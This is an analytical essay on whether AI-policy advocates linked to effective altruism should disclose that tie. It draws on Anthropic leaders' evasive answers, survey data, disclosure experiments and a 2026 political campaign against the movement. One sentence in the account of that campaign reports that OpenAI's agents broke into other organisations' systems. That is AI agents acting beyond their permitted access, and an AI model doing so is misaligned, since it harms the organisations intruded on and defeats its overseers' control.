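Another defender argued that companies should not claim allegiance to social movements at all, and that a firm with many Mormon employees is different from one that calls itself a Mormon company. That is a reason for a company not to say "we are an EA company", but the critics had not asked for such a statement.

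In a later profile, Daniela Amodei compared herself to someone who shares some ideas with a political ideology but has no political affiliation. This was a better answer because it admitted the shared ideas while declining the label.

### Why evasive answers backfire

Anthropic's ties to EA were never much of a secret. A New York Times feature reported that staff wore EA conference merchandise to the office, and that the company had so many links with prominent EA organisations that "it's hard to keep track of them all". Anthropic later hired Karnofsky without announcing it, but Fortune (2025) reported the move after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

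In an essay prompted by the Wired interview, one effective altruist argued that this kind of evasiveness had been common since FTX collapsed and was making things worse. Anyone who asks an executive about effective altruism probably already knows something about the executive's past, so dodging the question is unlikely to work, and it gives the questioner a better story than the tie itself would have.

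The essay offers several explanations for the habit, all labelled as speculation. Many of these people were students when a loose connection to a known racist or sexist could ruin someone's reputation, so they learned to fear guilt by association. Some follow bad advice from communications staff. Others privately define an effective altruist as a hardcore utilitarian, which lets them deny being one. The person asking probably just means someone who goes to the conferences.

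But the writer thinks the main cause is trauma. Within days in November 2022, the movement lost more than half of its expected funding and its most recognisable figure. People who had built their lives around it assumed that everyone else was judging them as harshly as they judged themselves, but most outsiders barely knew that effective altruism existed.

The essay also suggests answers that keep some distance without being evasive. In one, the speaker says she was involved with EA for several years and has a lot of sympathy for its core ideas, but sees her work at Anthropic as quite distinct from them, despite some overlapping concerns about advanced AI. She has disclosed the tie herself, which leaves a reporter nothing to uncover, and she has done so without vouching for anyone else in the movement.

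The trauma explanation for this evasiveness is hard to test. Another reader offered a simpler one, that more effective altruists are now close to power and have tactical reasons not to say what they think. The claim that outsiders barely notice the movement has also become less plausible since the Trump administration began attacking it. But the case against evasion depends only on how easily others can find someone's tie to effective altruism, not on why that person is evasive about it.

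Evasion can also make a publicly known tie look like a secret. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, Orlowski (2026) wrote that the fallout from a newspaper profile of Askell had revealed an influence "previously kept well hidden". New York Times readers had known about it for years, but Anthropic was badly placed to say so because its president had called the movement's name outdated. Non-profits face the same charge, as in Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The quotation marks around "independent" would have less force against a group that already names its backers prominently.

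Distancing itself from effective altruism did not protect Anthropic from political attack in 2026 either. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo circulating in the White House placed Dario Amodei at the foundation of the movement, even though he had denied in interviews that he was a member. The episode is evidence that denial gives little protection, but not that candour would have given more, since Trump's allies would probably have gone after an openly EA company too.

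Most of these examples involve prominent people, and outsiders hear about concealment only when it fails. Reporters look into the president of a company worth billions, but they are unlikely to look into a junior Senate aide who went to one EA conference as a student. If she dodged a question about the conference, she might well get away with it. The better reason for her to answer truthfully is that her employer is entitled to know.

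### The cost of silence to everyone else

The EA organiser in Switzerland has argued that silence about the affiliation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by staying silent but everyone does worse if all of them do. People look for someone to blame after a scandal, so they trace its links to EA, but hardly anyone traces the links behind a success. If the people who succeed do not mention EA's influence, the public hears mostly about the failures, and each remaining member has more reason to keep quiet.

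Suppose ten advocates have EA affiliations, and anyone who discloses theirs loses jobs and invitations worth 3 points. Each disclosure also improves EA's reputation a little, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten, including the person who disclosed.

An advocate who discloses alone gains 1 and loses 3, a net loss of 2, while the other nine each gain 1 and lose nothing. If all ten disclose, each gains 10 and loses 3, a net gain of 7. But whatever the others do, each advocate does better by 2 if she stays silent. If they all reason this way, nobody discloses and each gains 0 instead of 7.

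The result changes if the name is past repair and each disclosure is worth only 0.2 to each advocate:

| Benefit of one disclosure to each advocate | Result for someone who discloses alone | Result for each if all ten disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +7 |
| 0.2 | −2.8 | −1 |

With the lower benefit there is no dilemma, because silence is better for the group as well as for each member. Universal disclosure is better for the group only if the benefit is above 0.3, since ten times the benefit has to exceed the loss of 3. One commenter in the 2024 discussion doubted that the benefit is that large. They guessed that about 90% of news articles mentioning EA were negative, thought that scandals might have damaged the name beyond repair, and wanted to see data before making a sacrifice that might achieve nothing.

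The example also assumes that every disclosure does equal good, but the organiser's own argument suggests that the first ones do less. It draws on research about women in organisations where they are a small minority, whose colleagues treat them as "tokens" and take their behaviour as typical of all women. If only a few people are open about EA, listeners may likewise judge the whole movement by them. Its variety becomes visible only once many people have come forward, so the first to disclose may suffer the most and achieve the least. It therefore makes sense for people with secure careers to go first.

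Applying the example to AI policy raises another problem, because the benefit goes to people who gain when EA's reputation improves. An advocate who cares about AI legislation but not about the movement's future gains only if hostility to EA is also hurting her cause. It often is, since opponents use the label against AI regulation, but she may reasonably think she would help more by getting a good bill passed than by improving EA's reputation.

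The organiser gave one example in which openness helped. An AI governance organisation funded by Open Philanthropy had always been transparent about its founders' EA ties and its sources of money. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back, and many people blamed effective altruists. The organisation's leaders said that contacts outside the movement came to them for help understanding the events, though the organiser had expected the organisation's reputation to suffer. The leaders said being open took some extra work but did not feel like a sacrifice.

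This is a single anecdote, told by someone arguing for disclosure and based on what the organisation's leaders said about themselves. Contacts who had lost trust in them would have been less likely to call. It shows that an organisation can be open about its affiliation and still come through a crisis, but experiments on disclosure are a better guide to how often that happens.

### Keeping the ideas in view

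The web programme director of 80,000 Hours gives a different reason for mentioning the movement. In a memo that helps shape her team's strategy but does not represent the whole charity's position, she argues that work on AI needs the habits of thought that EA teaches. Nobody yet knows which efforts to make AI go well will help, so people have to keep rethinking their plans. If AI transforms the world, they will also face moral questions that common sense does little to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have. And a field full of money, power and hype needs a community that rewards people for doing the right thing even when something else would benefit them more.

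She considered other communities that might do this instead. The rationalists think flexibly and care about AI, but focus more on reasoning well than on doing good. The AI safety field outside EA has become more professional, which in her view leaves less room for explicit moral argument. She thought a new movement designed for the purpose would probably fail or take too long to build.

One critic replied that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic" and that its answers were no longer up for renegotiation. If so, teaching more people EA ideas would not make them flexible thinkers. The memo is about what to teach newcomers, so it gives a congressional fellow no particular reason to discuss her own past. But it is an argument against organisations removing every trace of EA from their public material, because recruits can't learn EA ideas from material that omits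 them.

By late 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, had chosen to open up under scrutiny rather than retreat. Its head, Zachary Robinson, who had been an Anthropic trustee at the time of the Wired interview, saw the scrutiny as an opportunity. "People are curious to learn about us now," he said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He thought people misread the movement partly because its ideas are a little strange and its members could explain them better. He also said that equating EA with AI safety would be false, since global health and development had received much more of its money for many years.

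Others made a similar case that October. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complained that much of the movement was not speaking up, so the public was judging it by the minority who think AI will probably kill everyone. She suspected that many in that minority privately believed the risk was smaller but sounded certain to spur action. Leahy and Alfour had criticised a similar fault from the opposite point of view. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist communication*, Masley (2026) encouraged more people to talk about EA ideas but did not think this meant endorsing everyone who holds them. He wrote that he can talk at length about the philosopher Quine without guaranteeing that any given group of Quine's admirers is professional or safe.

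Peter Singer (2026) wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" revealed more about the department than about the movement he had helped to launch.

Everyone already knows about Robinson and Singer's affiliation, so they lose almost nothing by being open about it, and even a small benefit makes it worth speaking. A Horizon fellow in a Republican office may still lose the full 3, in the terms of the invented example, although she would benefit from whatever they do to improve effective altruism's reputation.

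## What surveys, experiments and the 2026 attacks show

The risk an advocate takes by mentioning effective altruism depends partly on whether the listener has heard of it. Up to spring 2025, nearly all Americans had never heard of it. The best evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the general public and the movement's members.

### How many people know the name

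Simple polls exaggerate how many people know of effective altruism. In 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with it, and 22% said yes. Both words in the name are ordinary English, so people can easily think they recognise it. To measure such false recognition, Rethink Priorities includes an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", in its list. About 8% of Americans say they have heard of it, more than the 5% who say they have heard of longtermism, a real term.

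Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a series of large surveys that began in 2024, therefore tests the people who pick "Effective Altruism" from the list. Those who say they have at least a basic understanding of it must explain it in their own words. An answer passes the looser of two tests if it alludes to some of the core ideas. It passes the stricter test only if it clearly mentions an idea such as doing the most good through charity or a career, or the movement's well-known figures and scandals. Answers copied from a website don't count.

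| Survey | US adults | Claimed to know EA | Passed the looser test | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before FTX collapsed | 6,130 | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | – | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| Pulse, July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Pulse, February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

The estimates are too rough to establish a real decline from 2.6% to under 1%, but they do show that FTX did not make effective altruism a household name.

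### What people who know it think of it

*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) found that 65–70% of the people who passed either test in the 2025 survey had a positive view of effective altruism and 20–28% had a negative one. The 2024 results were less favourable, with 51% positive and 38% negative among those who passed the stricter test. The difference between the two years could easily be chance, because the groups were so small. In 2024, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained the term, and all nine disliked the movement. They made up more than half of its critics, so there were fewer than 18 critics in the whole sample of 4,890.

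The dislike is clearly linked to FTX. In 2025, people who passed the stricter test rated the movement 4.4 on average if they knew of FTX and 5.6 if they did not. But one of the survey's authors pointed out that hearing about FTX would not necessarily turn the movement's admirers against it, since some critics may have learned of effective altruism only through the scandal.

Rethink Priorities surveyed students on campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, just after the FTX exchange collapsed. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) originally reported that 18 of the 233 students who had encountered effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. A reader calculated that this was 7.7%, which she thought was not so small. West then found that only 13 of the 18 had encountered effective altruism, and corrected the figure to 13 of 233, or 5.6%. (The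 corrected text still equates the 13 with 1.1% of all respondents, a percentage that seems to be for the 18.) Even the corrected figure probably understates the damage, because the survey asked students what "effective altruism" meant and where they had first heard the term, but not whether they had any concerns. Another reader noted that it should have asked this.

The movement's members took the collapse much harder. Of 951 who rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and only 4% a higher one. More than 30% of members said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. This supports the suspicion that effective altruists overestimated how harshly outsiders were judging them.

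People who have never heard of the movement react well to a short description of it, but less well if they are Republicans:

| Reaction to the description, 2025 | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| All who had not heard of EA | 57% | 7% |
| Democrats | 67% | 4% |
| Republicans | 50% | 10% |

In the 2024 survey, 73% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans responded positively, so support fell in both parties before the administration began its campaign. The description is also favorable: it opens with evidence and reasoning, gives cost-effective charities as its example, and mentions artificial intelligence only at the end. Republicans who like that description may feel differently about a movement that wants to regulate AI companies.

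Peter Singer wrote in October 2026 that effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. He cited an article in The Economist and gave no percentage. The claim fits the Pulse results, but how strong the evidence is depends on how the pollster checked that people were familiar with the tenets. The YouGov poll relied on people's own reports. In that poll, 81% of those who said they knew of effective altruism approved of it, but many of them were probably guessing from the name.

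### Why the national figures say little about Congress

There appears to be no public survey of what legislators, their staff or federal officials think of effective altruism. A national sample of 5,000 contains too few of them to help, and they are far from typical. Awareness of effective altruism peaks between the ages of 25 and 45, rises with income and education, and is higher still among graduates of elite universities, where earlier work by Rethink Priorities suggested that it might average over 10%. Many congressional aides fit this description, and they also had access to Politico's reporting on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

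West had heard claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX" and found them plausible. But he also guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. Both views are impressions, and the surveys predate the attacks of September 2026, which may well have made the name "effective altruism" more familiar and more partisan.

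The finding that one American in a hundred knows the term is therefore almost useless to a Horizon fellow. It is more useful to a campaigner who speaks to the general public. Most of her listeners have no opinion of the label, good or bad, so she has little reason to bring it up or to worry if someone else does.

### Is it cheaper to volunteer an awkward fact?

Psychologists call volunteering damaging information about one's own side "stealing thunder", and have tested it mostly in mock trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave mock jurors different versions of the same case. Some heard a damaging fact about one side from the opposing lawyer, others heard it first from that side's own lawyer, and the rest never heard it. In both a criminal and a civil case, the fact did less harm when the side volunteered it, apparently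 because jurors then found that side more credible.

This supports the advice to answer questions like Wired's frankly, but it is weaker support for raising a tie nobody has asked about. The jurors who heard the fact from the opposing lawyer were certain to hear it, whereas a junior aide's student conference may never come up.

Suppose that an advocate loses 3 points by volunteering a tie, as in the earlier invented example, and that she would lose 6 if an opponent exposed it. Silence then has the smaller expected loss if the chance of exposure is below 50%. At a 10% chance, its expected loss is 0.6 points. The president of a famous AI company should assume a chance close to 100%, which makes the expected loss from silence about twice the loss from volunteering the tie. The experiments support the assumption that exposure does more damage, but not the two-to-one ratio. The calculation also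 covers only the advocate's own interests and leaves out her employer's legitimate interest in knowing who is advising the office.

*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) reports later experiments in which volunteering a damaging fact no longer helped once the opposing lawyer told jurors it was a tactic. Opponents could say the same about an advocate who sounds rehearsed when she discloses her ties.

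Other experiments tested whether disclosure protects the listener, and their results are less encouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

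| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Paid for high estimates, conflict hidden | About $20 | About $17 |
| Paid for high estimates, conflict disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing their conflict of interest made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but by too little, so their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know about the conflict.

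Disclosure can also pressure the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow the advice, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could change their minds later in private.

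These results may not fully carry over to a congressional office. The advisers in the coin experiment made money from bad estimates and had no reputation to protect, while a fellow works with the same people for a year. An aide can also seek a second opinion, which the estimators could not. The results fit a funding tie better than a philosophical one, because believing that AI might kill everyone is different from being paid to say so. They support Tim Stretton's objection that disclosing a funder's interest does not remove it. They also suggest that Horizon could send each host office a written account of its donors before a fellow arrives, so that she doesn't have to disclose them face to face and the office can consider the information without her in the room.

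### The campaign of September 2026

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began before anyone in it put much emphasis on effective altruism. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was scaring governments into passing rules that would hold back its competitors. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A person familiar with his thinking said he was referring to Anthropic (Albergotti, 2026, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*).

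On 27 February, during a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for every lawful purpose, Hegseth published a post accusing Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocking its terms of service as "defective altruism". The post, which Peacock (2026) reproduced the same day in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, also barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Forlini quoted Hegseth's phrase beside statements from September without dating it, which makes the later campaign look slightly larger than it was.

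Effective altruists disagreed about what to make of the attack. In *Department of War*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hegseth's post, one person had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with half the political spectrum and that its members seemed intent on making it worse.

The wider campaign followed a run of bad news about AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In mid-September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

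The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, by now an outside adviser, described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 16 September 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 17 September 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy in a series of memes.

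The memo that named Amodei began circulating in the White House the following week. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there wrote it. In a copy obtained by Curi and Caputo, the adviser blamed the movement for having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and for putting "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for shrimp welfare. A section headed "The Anthropic knot" listed the ties of Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband. The memo also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect any of them to Amodei.

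### Did distance protect Anthropic?

One reading of these events is that distancing failed. Anthropic's leaders had played down the connection for more than a year before the memo, which still placed Amodei at the movement's foundation. Critics on the other side were not persuaded either. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the company "basically an EA organization". The company did gain something from its denials, since Curi and Caputo quoted them. But the memo's case rested on who had built which institutions and who had married whom, which the company could not rebut by declining a label.

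The distancing may instead have come too late. The ties were already years old in 2025, when Daniela Amodei told Wired that she didn't identify with the terminology, and nothing she said then could have removed them. A founder who had never had such ties would have given the memo's author less material. If this is right, it helps newcomers to AI policy who are deciding whether to join the movement, but not people who joined long ago.

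Anthropic would probably have been a target anyway. Sacks was attacking it over regulation in 2025 and was still making the same charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Hegseth's complaint was about what the military could do with Claude. People close to the administration told Axios they saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

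Comparing Amodei with the other executives gives this reading some support. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, and OpenAI had accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, yet Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of AI doom. So neither calling for a slowdown nor having an old EA grant was enough to make someone the main target. Amodei had closer ties to EA than the others, but he also had worse relations with the White House, and one case isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

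If the effective altruism label was a convenient way for the administration to attack a company it already disliked, an advocate who drops the label should not expect much relief from such attacks as long as she keeps asking for rules the administration opposes.

### Funding ties and criticism from the left

Outsiders have also publicised the ties of smaller organisations. On 17 September, in the middle of the campaign, Crozier reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing groups that warned the public about AI. Four months earlier, Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, had reported that left-leaning organisations had given significant funding to three groups advising Anthropic on election safeguards. Lucas included one of the three even though it was a centre-right think tank.

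Humans First campaigns among conservatives for AI safeguards. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, accused the group of being a fake grassroots movement built with EA money. The source is hostile, and a group can take a grant and still have real supporters. But the accusation works best against a group whose supporters did not know who funded it. Humans First could weaken the accusation by naming its donors on its front page, although a conservative audience might still object to those donors.

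Renaming an organization does not seem to stop this kind of reporting. Ten months after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Scribner introduced it as "an EA-linked organization" and gave both names. The grantmaker had other reasons for the change, but a group that renames itself to avoid being associated with EA can expect the same treatment.

Appeasing the right would not satisfy critics on the left either, who object mostly to the movement's money. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) made the narrower charge that a movement which claims to care about distant strangers spends more and more of its money on effective altruists. It noted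 that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, had recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud in the FTX case.

An AI policy group can answer Jacobin's charge only by showing where its money comes from and what that money pays for. Silence about the founders' beliefs would neither help nor hurt. Hostile reporters in both camps are mainly tracing grants, which is another reason to treat disclosure of funding separately from disclosure of beliefs.

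### Public fear of AI during the campaign

Many Americans still feared AI despite the campaign. A Politico poll that Forlini cited in late September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. She wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began, but a single poll cannot show that the attacks caused it. The break-ins by AI agents and the warnings from the heads of the leading companies came at about the same time, and either could have frightened people regardless of what the Department of War did.

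The first Pulse survey gives a better idea of how much the label might hurt advocates with the public. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats rated the importance of AI risk about equally, even though the description of effective altruism appealed much more to Democrats. An advocate addressing Republican voters could therefore start with AI risk, a concern they already shared, because starting with effective altruism would add a partisan disagreement to a subject that did not yet have one.
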